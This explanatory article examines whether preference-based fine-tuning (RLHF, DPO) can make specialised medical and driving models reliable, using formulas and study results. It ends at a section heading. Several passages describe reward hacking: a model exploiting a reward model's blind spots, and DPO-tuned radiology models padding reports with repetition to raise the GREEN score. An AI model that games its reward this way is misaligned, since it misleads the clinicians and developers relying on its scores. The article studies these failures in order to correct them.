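# Can preference-based fine-tuning fix reliability failures in specialised safety-critical models?

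## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what reliability means here

Preference-based fine-tuning further trains an AI model on judgements that one output is better than another. It became widely known for making chatbots follow instructions. Researchers have since tried it on models that do a single job in medicine, driving and other fields where errors can injure people. Whether it can make these models reliable depends on how it changes their outputs and on what "reliable" means.

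A model that writes reports on chest X-rays can receive a single image, with no earlier examination of any kind, and still write that the lungs show changes "as seen on prior CT" or that a pale patch has grown since the last examination. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, treat this as a long-standing fault of report-writing models. It probably arises because radiologists often do have the earlier scan, so the reports the model learned from are full of comparisons. A doctor who receives such a draft has to check each comparison against the records. If there is no earlier scan, a line like "cardiac size is unchanged" is misleading and doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is enlarged.

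To stop the model from inventing comparisons, developers could remove the comparisons from the original training reports and retrain it from scratch, but this is expensive and they would have to repeat it for every fault found later. They could instead train the finished model a little further on clean reports for it to imitate. With preference-based fine-tuning, they would give the model two versions of the same report, one with the invented comparison and one without, and train it towards the clean version and away from the other.

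### From imitation to comparison

Before preference-based fine-tuning, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect inputs with good example answers and train the model to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or a fragment of one) in those answers. Training reduces a loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. The loss counts every token in the same way, so in the phrase "no pneumothorax" (no air has leaked around the lung), the word "no" counts the same as a comma, even though removing it would reverse the finding. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) therefore calls this objective an indirect proxy for the quality of a whole answer. SFT also gives developers no way to mark an output as bad, so they can only leave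 faults out of the examples.

A preference pair consists of an input $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. Contractors on the project's simpler tasks needed three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach the backflip.

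To turn choices into a training signal, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

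Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. The model is idealised because it assumes that judges almost always agree when the gap is large enough, whereas real people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

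### Reward models and the penalty for straying

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the first use of the method on language models to 2019. OpenAI introduced the version that became standard three years later, with a model called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

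The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the tuned model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number estimating how much people would like an answer. Training reduces $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, which shrinks as the score $r$ of the preferred answer $y_w$ rises relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human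 feedback (RLHF).

Left to itself, the last step would go wrong. The reward model has seen only a certain range of answers, and outside that range its scores mean little, so a model that chases the score will sooner or later find text that scores well and is worthless. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning. Training then maximises

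$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers that the model in training produces, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same output. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of straying.

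Raters judged InstructGPT to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should draw only on text the user has supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That is a good result for a writing assistant, but at the same rate, about one in five medical summaries would contain made-up information.

### What the penalised objective settles on

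The penalised objective has an exact solution, and much of the argument over reliability becomes easier to follow with the solution in hand. Written out, the objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's answers. Dividing by $\beta$ and gathering the terms turns this into minus the divergence between $\pi$ and a particular target distribution, plus a constant that training cannot affect. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible $\pi$ is the target itself:

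$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, so preference tuning reweights answers the model could already produce.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of cases of some kind, and for simplicity, that each answer is either correct or failing. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the value that Banerjee and colleagues used for their X-ray model, and let the reward of the correct answer exceed that of the failing one by 0.3. The odds of failure start at 5 to 95, or 0.0526. Tuning divides them by $\exp(0.3/0.1) = e^3$, which is about 20. This lowers the odds to 0.0026 and the failure rate from 5% to 0.26%.

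Suppose the reward instead scores the failing answer 0.3 higher, as it might if raters find that answer more fluent or more reassuring. The same factor of 20 then multiplies the odds of failure, raising them to 1.06, and the model fails about 51% of the time.

Worryingly little disagreement among judges separates the two outcomes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.3 means that judges pick the correct answer 57% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. The table shows the results of the two formulas for a range of cases, all with a starting failure rate of 5% and $\beta$ at 0.1.

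| How often judges pick the correct answer | Reward gap in its favour | Failure rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.3 | 0.26% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 48% | −0.1 | 12.5% |
| 43% | −0.3 | 51% |

A higher $\beta$ reduces both the gain and the harm. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.3 in the right direction lowers the failure rate only to 3.8%. No setting keeps the benefit where the reward is right and removes the damage where it is wrong, because the same $\beta$ applies to every case while the reward gap varies. A model can improve on the common cases that fill its training data and get worse on unusual ones, and its average score may barely reflect the decline.

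Because fine-tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a right answer that starts out very unlikely can remain unlikely. A twentyfold boost raises a probability of one in 100,000 to only one in 5,000, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

These figures describe an optimum that real training only approaches. They also assume the reward is known, but in practice a reward model estimates it from limited data. So they are best read as a guide to the direction and rough strength of the effect.

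### Direct preference optimization

The reward model and the reinforcement learning make RLHF laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. If the tuned probabilities follow from the reward, then the reward follows from the tuned probabilities: solving for it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is awkward, since computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and in the difference that term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair and reduce by ordinary training, with no separate reward model:

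$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big), \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. As before, $x$ is the input, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected outputs, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The ratio $\rho_w$ measures how much more likely the preferred output has become since tuning began, and $\rho_l$ does the same for the rejected output. The loss falls as $\rho_w$ increases relative to $\rho_l$.

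At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step then raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger updates for pairs the model still orders wrongly. In the X-ray case, $y_l$ is the report with the invented comparison and $y_w$ is the same report without it, so training targets that comparison.

In practice, however, Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs, and training often lowers the probability of both, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability may shift to answers that appear in no pair. This matters for a model whose unexamined outputs reach patients, although Lambert adds that the practical effect of lowering both probabilities is still poorly understood.

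Direct preference optimization (DPO) spread once developers discovered in late 2023 that it needed an unusually low learning rate. Reinforcement learning has tended to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons, but DPO is simple, and research groups can run it without a large laboratory's budget.

### Where the pairs come from

Many preference datasets contain no human choices. Human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method use other sources instead.

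One source of preference pairs is an answer key. In mathematics, a correct solution becomes the preferred output and an incorrect one the rejected output. In medicine, the key may be a radiologist's reference report, and the draft closer to it is preferred. Another source is a second AI model that acts as judge or editor. Banerjee and colleagues made their pairs by having GPT-4 delete comparisons from existing radiology reports and marking the edited versions as preferred. Lambert says in a lecture that academic studies find pairs from AI models perform about as well as human ones, though he describes the overall picture as mixed.

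The loss is the same in every case, but the source of the reward's sign affects where that sign is likely to be wrong. An answer key gives the right sign when the key is correct and covers the question. An AI judge can give the wrong sign when it fails to recognise an error. Human experts may know things that neither the key nor the judge captures, but they also get tired, favour fluent prose and disagree with each other. A preferred output only has to be better than the one it is compared with, so it can still be wrong. For example, a pair can consist of two wrong diagnoses, one less dangerous than the other.

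### Reliability and average accuracy

A specialised model does one kind of task in one field, such as reporting chest X-rays or planning a car's path. Because the task is narrow, developers can define failure more precisely than they could for a general chatbot.

NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the term "safety-critical" to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure. One of its criteria is whether software processes or displays data that people use to make safety-critical decisions, so a report-writing model can qualify even if a doctor signs every report. *Safety Critical*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, includes diagnostic equipment and autonomous driving but excludes a car's entertainment system.

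Accuracy and reliability are different properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values and reliability as performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningless without a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers, and supporting evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark provides none of these. They also argue that the evidence expires when the system changes, which happens in every round of preference tuning.

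Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose both average 90% over many attempts at the same ten questions. One always gets the same question wrong and the rest right, while the other has a 90% chance of getting each question right on any attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over the questions, where $p$ is the success rate on each. The first model scores 1 and the second 0.64. A hospital could work around the first model's failures by sending that kind of question to a person, but it couldn't predict which questions the second would get wrong.

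Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues draw from aviation, nuclear power and other fields. The others are robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether stated confidence matches results) and safety (a limit on the harm when something fails). They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the risk from a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested general-purpose agents, so the finding does not carry over directly to specialised models, but it does show that capability can improve without a similar improvement in reliability.

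The strictest safety engineering standards also require much lower failure rates than those in the worked example. The international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, grades protective functions by how often they may fail dangerously when called on. IEEE gives the range for the lowest grade as one in 10 to one in 100, and for the highest as one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The comparison is loose, since many errors in a report endanger nobody. Still, a model whose failure rate has been cut from 5% to 0.26% by tuning fails about once in 380 cases, about 26 times as often as the highest grade allows.

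Four kinds of failure need separate treatment in preference tuning because they respond differently to training. A single failure rate adds them together, but which failures remain matters as much as how many. An *unwanted habit* is something the model does although it is capable of better, such as the invented earlier scan. *Missing knowledge or misperception* means that the model lacks a fact or fails to register something in its input. For example, the X-ray model of Banerjee and colleagues received its images at 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which a small nodule can vanish. *Misplaced confidence* is a mismatch between how sure outputs sound and how often they are right, so the reader cannot tell which ones to check. *Breakdown in rare cases* occurs when a model that does well on ordinary inputs fails on unusual ones, such as an uncommon disease or a pedestrian lying in the road. These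 kinds overlap, since a model may fail on a rare disease because it knows nothing about it.

Researchers and developers disagree about whether preference-based fine-tuning can make specialised models more reliable, and they hold three main positions. The first is that experts can recognise a good output more easily than they can write one, so their comparisons are the most direct way to repair a model that already has most of the knowledge it needs. The second is that preference is a poor substitute for truth where the truth can be checked, and that training should instead score outputs against known answers, reference reports or explicit written criteria. The third is that tuning moves failures around more than it removes them, because training against a visible fault tends to produce another that developers are not measuring.

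## The case for expert preferences as a repair

An emergency doctor reading a triage note can often see at once that a patient is in the wrong queue, but would struggle to write rules that put every patient in the right one. Supporters of expert preferences argue that if developers need a complete specification before training can start, most of what the doctor knows never reaches the model. The doctor can compare two of the model's outputs and pick the better one without such a specification.

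### Recognising a good output and specifying one

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks of this kind. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the idea explicit a year later in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If that holds, people can train a model to do things they cannot do themselves. They also don't have to work out which of many steps led to a good or bad result, because the training algorithm does that.

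Driving is a common example. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, points out that people can easily judge whether a manoeuvre is safe and comfortable, but that it is extremely hard to write a reward function that defines these qualities precisely. Training a model to imitate human drivers has trouble with the same qualities. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two planned paths can be equally far from the path a human driver took, even if one brakes hard needlessly and the other is smooth. A training loss that measures only distance treats them as equally good.

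The argument from recognition also has some theoretical support. RLHF's edge over DPO is odd, because passing the preference pairs through a reward model can only lose information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations using models that summarise text. The best-supported explanation was that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Where the gap exists, RLHF can learn a fairly simple judge from the pairs and then search only among the models that judge would approve. However, this finding favours RLHF over DPO, the less laborious method that most of the studies below used.

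Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is no easier than giving one. The exception does not apply if the user also wants an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

The argument also depends on experts preferring the safer output. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) disputes this after comparing clinicians' blind choices between answers with clinicians' ratings of harmlessness and accuracy.

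### What a rejected example adds

Supporters think preference pairs are most useful for correcting the mistakes a particular model tends to make, because a set of good examples doesn't include those mistakes.

*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* gives the example of a doctor who dictates that the gallbladder is enlarged, that there are gallstones, and then "size 8.6 x 4.6", without saying which the size refers to. An experienced physician knows from the figures that it is the gallbladder. A model trained only to imitate good reports may attach them to the stones, which changes the diagnosis. To correct such errors, the developers had their fine-tuned model write reports for all the cues in their dataset, and an AI evaluator scored them for accuracy and completeness. The developers used reports that scored too low as rejected examples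 and paired each with the correct report for the same cue.

Expert ratings suggest that preference training can reduce severe errors more than imitation does. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), experts checked image captions from LLaVA-Med, a medical model with about seven billion parameters. The original model severely misread the image in 82.5% of captions, compared with 85% after SFT and 67.5% and 50% after two variants of DPO. On radiology reports, SFT lowered the rate from 82.5% to 77.5%, while the same two variants lowered it to 60% and 57.5%. The rejected examples used in DPO therefore helped, but even the better variant severely misread the image in at least half of its outputs on both tasks.

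### Four clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT and DPO on a wider range of tasks. They used two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Each task had fewer than 5,000 training examples, because a single hospital could not realistically collect many more. They first trained each model with SFT until its error on held-out examples levelled off. They then applied DPO to the best resulting model, using the same examples plus a rejected answer for each. Because the error had already levelled off, more SFT would probably not have produced the gains that followed.

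The tasks differed in where the answers came from:

- **Simple classification.** GPT-4 wrote descriptions of patients with white blood cells in their urine, and three physicians corrected and varied them. The model had to say whether the patient also had the symptoms of a urinary tract infection. A physician's diagnosis was the preferred answer and the other diagnosis the rejected one.
- **Triage.** Savage sorted real messages from patients at Stanford clinics by urgency, and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The label that Savage did not choose became the rejected answer. The team left out ambiguous messages, which presumably made the task easier than it is in a clinic.
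- **Clinical reasoning.** The model answered questions from medical licensing exams without seeing the multiple-choice options. The exam key supplied the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen wrong option served as the rejected one. Physicians graded the results.
- **Summarisation.** The model condensed a synthetic discharge note into two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and Llama 2, an older and weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the results from one to five.

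The table gives the scores before tuning, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The F1 score combines the share of a model's assignments to a category that are correct and the share of the category's items that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3, untuned | SFT | DPO | Mistral, untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
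| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who should reply (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Simple classification (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For Mistral's choice of who should reply after SFT, the paper's abstract gives 0.52 and the body gives 0.58. The 0.52 figure is almost certainly right, because it agrees with the more detailed results in the study's 2024 preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*.

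On clinical reasoning, DPO added about 30 correct answers out of 410 for each model, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The result is more striking because the preference pairs were crude. They used random wrong options, some of which the model might never have chosen, and a physician who picked out tempting mistakes might have taught it more. Even so, a model that gets only 40% of exam questions right is nowhere near good enough for use with patients.

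The summaries are weaker evidence because GPT-4 graded models that had been learning to write like GPT-4. A rise of a tenth of a point may reflect a closer match in style more than a better summary.

DPO added nothing on simple classification, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. That fits the exception Leike and colleagues made for yes-or-no questions, but DPO mostly helped with triage, where each decision is also a choice between two labels. Savage and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, whereas seeing right and wrong answers together lets a model pick up subtler patterns. In a fifth task, which appears only in the preprint, the models had to work out the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values. Neither method produced a significant improvement, and the best F1 score was 0.27.

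The study supports only part of the case for expert preferences. The physicians supplied or checked correct answers, and the rejected answers were derived mechanically or came from another model. No expert compared two of a model's outputs and chose the better one. The results are therefore good evidence that rejected examples help, but little evidence that experts' ability to recognise the better output does. Replacing expert comparisons in this way is common. For example, the review *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates RLHF with a system in which an AI model made the judgements.

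### When a better score hides a worse error

The preprint also breaks down the triage results by type of error, and shows that DPO greatly reduced a serious one, the failure to send a message to a physician when it needed one. Before tuning, Llama 3 correctly routed only 30% of the messages that needed a physician. SFT raised this to 34% and DPO to 80%. Mistral rose from 20% to 25% with SFT and 64% with DPO. In exchange, physicians received more messages that an assistant could have handled, which wastes time but is much less dangerous.

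On urgency, the headline scores are misleading. Llama 3's F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but the share of urgent messages it recognised fell from 89% to 76% after SFT and to 63% after DPO. Its score improved because it raised fewer false alarms, correctly identifying 90% of non-urgent messages, up from 70%. Mistral appears not to have benefited, judging by its headline score, but the share of urgent messages it recognised rose from 63% to 76%.

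The published F1 score seems to measure how well the models found non-urgent messages. All six urgency scores in the table can be reproduced by calculating F1 for those messages and assuming that about 17% of the messages were urgent. The test set held 200 messages, only a few dozen of them urgent, so these percentages could shift in a larger test. But a clinic that chose between the two tuned models by F1 score would have picked the one that missed more urgent messages.

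DPO may still be able to teach urgency. In these pairs, a missed emergency and a false alarm counted as equally bad, but the developers could have weighted them differently. Expert labels are not enough if neither the training nor the final score accounts for which mistakes hurt people.

### Turning takeovers into pairs

Supporters also value preference tuning because it can use failures that appear after a model is deployed. When a driver takes over from a self-driving car in trouble, the system can log what it was about to do and what the driver did instead. Those two actions form a preference pair that nobody has to label by hand.

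In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training method around such takeovers. Their model takes in images from six cameras and produces a planned path along with steering, throttle and brake commands. It had learned to drive by imitating recorded driving. Small errors are known to build up in models trained this way, because each error takes the car off the demonstrated path and the next decision starts from a less familiar position. The recordings contain few examples of recovery because the demonstrator rarely needed to recover.

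No public collection of takeovers existed, so the team generated them in a driving simulator. The "expert" was PDM-Lite, a program that follows hand-written rules and reads the exact position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator. It ran alongside the model and took control for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. The team focused on the types of situation the model handled worst.

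Each takeover then served two purposes. The model first imitated the expert's actions, mixed in with its original demonstrations, using an established technique called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). After that came preference tuning, with the expert's action as the preferred output $y_w$ and the model's own most probable action as the rejected output $y_l$. The loss is a variant of DPO:

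$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here $x$ is the driving situation, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants set to 0.1, and the other symbols are the same as in the DPO loss. The constant $\gamma$ sets a target margin between the two actions. The last term brings the loss to zero once the expert's action is the model's first choice, so the pair no longer affects training. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss has no reference model, so it does not penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The imitation stage, which repeatedly trains on the original demonstrations, therefore has to preserve the model's ordinary driving.

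The team then let the updated model drive, collected new takeovers, and repeated both stages. Each round produced about 5,800 to 8,600 samples and took 18 hours of training, including three hours of preference tuning. Because the rejected action always came from the latest version of the model, training kept targeting mistakes the model still made.

Liu and colleagues tested the resulting model on Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes with situations such as merging, overtaking and emergency braking. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions affected what happened next. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with a deduction for infractions, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes that the model finished on time and without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%, and its success rate in emergency-braking situations rose from 36.67% to 56.67%.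 On a separate benchmark of hidden hazards that the model had not trained on, its average score rose from 68.17 to 76.67.

However, the tuned model did slightly worse on the usual measure of imitation, the average distance between its planned paths and the recorded ones, which rose from 0.87 to 0.91 metres. A developer who looked only at that measure would have rejected the tuned model, even though it drove better.

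The team tested the stages separately to find out how much each contributed. These runs did not use the full repeated procedure, so even the combined version scores lower than the final model.

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference tuning only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then preference tuning | 65.85 | 34.88% |

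Adding preference tuning to imitation raised the success rate by five percentage points, or about 11 routes out of 220. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the expert's action more likely but does not suppress the bad one. Preference tuning alone has the opposite problem, since the original model often lacks the ability to recover. This fits the formula for the optimum, since reweighting does little for a correct action that starts with almost no probability, and imitation has to raise that probability first.

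The gains stopped after the fourth round. The team attributes this to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights as objects but does not recognise whether they are red or green, so takeovers cannot teach the car to obey them. The system also needed a hand-written rule that presses the throttle when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any tuning on takeovers, that rule alone raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82, even though the car committed more infractions and its success rate hardly changed. A higher driving score therefore does not always mean safer driving. The tuned model still failed on about six routes in ten, while PDM-Lite, which has a perfect view of the road, completed 83.49%.

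### Learning from corrections in hospitals

In a hospital, the nearest equivalent of a takeover is a clinician's edit to a note drafted by AI. Clinicians already make these edits, and each one leaves a worse and a better version of the note. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) show in *Actionable Feedback* that these pairs need to be used with care. They studied 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI product had drafted part of the clinical note. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information that was not available to the model, perhaps from a recent test result or an unrecorded conversation. Training a model to reproduce such additions teaches it to make things up.

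To measure the harm, the team simulated edits to hospital summaries and trained three small models on the corrected versions, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. The models captured more of what clinicians had written in their own summaries, but they also made more claims that the patient's records did not support. One model's accuracy score dropped from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the damage and kept much of the benefit. Nurse practitioners then reviewed summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the untuned model more faithful to the records than the model trained on unfiltered edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untuned one.

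Preference pairs would probably carry the same risk when the expert's choice depends on information the model doesn't have. If a draft loses because it left out a fact that only the clinician knew, training favours drafts that guess at such facts. The problem may also affect *TakeAD*, because PDM-Lite can react to a pedestrian who is still hidden from the cameras.

### The limits of small models

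The tuned models in these studies did better on average than the models they started from, and in several cases better than models tuned by imitation alone. But they were small, and most were still far too unreliable to use unsupervised. Supporters attribute this unreliability to the models rather than the method. Savage and colleagues expect the same pattern in larger models, which they lacked the resources to test. They estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 16 graphics processors, while theirs needed one.

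Preference tuning may help larger models more, because a more capable model has more good answers for the tuning to bring out. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained models on pairwise comparisons in areas without checkable answers, judges preferred the tuned model to the original 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% of the time at 14 billion. The tasks were not clinical and the comparisons did not come from human experts, so the result supports this argument only indirectly.

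Large companies have also collected more expert judgements than any hospital could. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that responses falling short of the company's standards dropped by 65–80%. These figures suggest that expert feedback can change a large model's behaviour considerably, although they do not separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of anything else OpenAI changed.

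Scale has not removed the dangerous errors, however. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* which found that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to an emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* cautions that the researchers tested the system at a single point in time and that updates may change its performance. Supporters of expert preferences would use each missed emergency in the next round of training. That would work only if the training improved clinical decisions as well as scores, and *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* presents evidence that scores can improve when decisions do not.

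## The case for checkable rewards and written criteria instead

Most chest X-rays in a hospital archive come with a radiologist's report. Supporters of checkable rewards see little point in asking another radiologist which of two AI drafts is better when that report already records what the image shows. They agree that a model can learn from its own better and worse outputs, but they object to using human preference to decide which are better, because people also respond to fluency, length and a reassuring tone. Tuning can turn even a slight bias of this kind into many more failures, as the worked example of a model with a 5% failure rate showed.

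Where no reference answer exists, supporters would have experts write down what a good answer must contain and let a program check each point.

### Pairs from reference reports

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to apply preference tuning to CheXagent, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes chest X-ray reports. Collecting enough feedback from radiologists would have cost too much, so they used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with the original reports. CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 training examples, and an automatic metric scored each one against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring report became the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. The team dropped examples where all four reports tied.

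The reference report makes judging much easier because an AI judge only has to compare two texts. Without the reference, it would have to look at the image, as a human judge does.

The team tried two scores, GREEN and BERTScore. GREEN uses a language model to find clinically significant errors and findings that match the reference. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning and isn't specialised for medicine. Because a model will usually improve on the score it trains against, the team also graded the results with CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, from a report. The table gives the average CheXbert score after DPO for CheXagent and its smaller but stronger successor, CheXagent-2.

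| Score used to choose the pairs | CheXagent | CheXagent-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no preference tuning) | 47.9 | 55.1 |
| GREEN | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| BERTScore | 53.7 | 55.0 |

DPO clearly improved CheXagent's reports without lowering its average accuracy on six other X-ray tasks, which stayed at 76%. A variant of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad brought its report score to 54.6. CheXagent-2 gained little, and most of its changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

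The evidence from human review is thin, since a radiologist marked up reports for only three cases. In one, the tuned version of CheXagent-2 found fluid around both lungs that the original had missed. But the tuned report also called the enlarged heart "stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan. Banerjee and colleagues set out to remove such comparisons, which a score based on radiologists' own reports probably does little to discourage.

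### Longer reports, higher scores

Training exposed a weakness in how GREEN handles length. When Hein and colleagues used it to choose the best training settings, the reports from the DPO version of CheXagent grew from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' own reports averaged 58.4 words. Tuning had greatly amplified a slight bias in the training pairs, where the preferred reports were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones.

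The team responded with a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v, 1)}$$

Here $v$ is the length of the generated report divided by the length of the reference report. A report that scores 0.4 but is twice as long as the radiologist's drops to 0.2, while a report shorter than the radiologist's keeps its score. The team used the new score to choose among training settings, without building new pairs. The best DPO version by this measure produced reports averaging 68.7 words.

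### Scoring a group of answers

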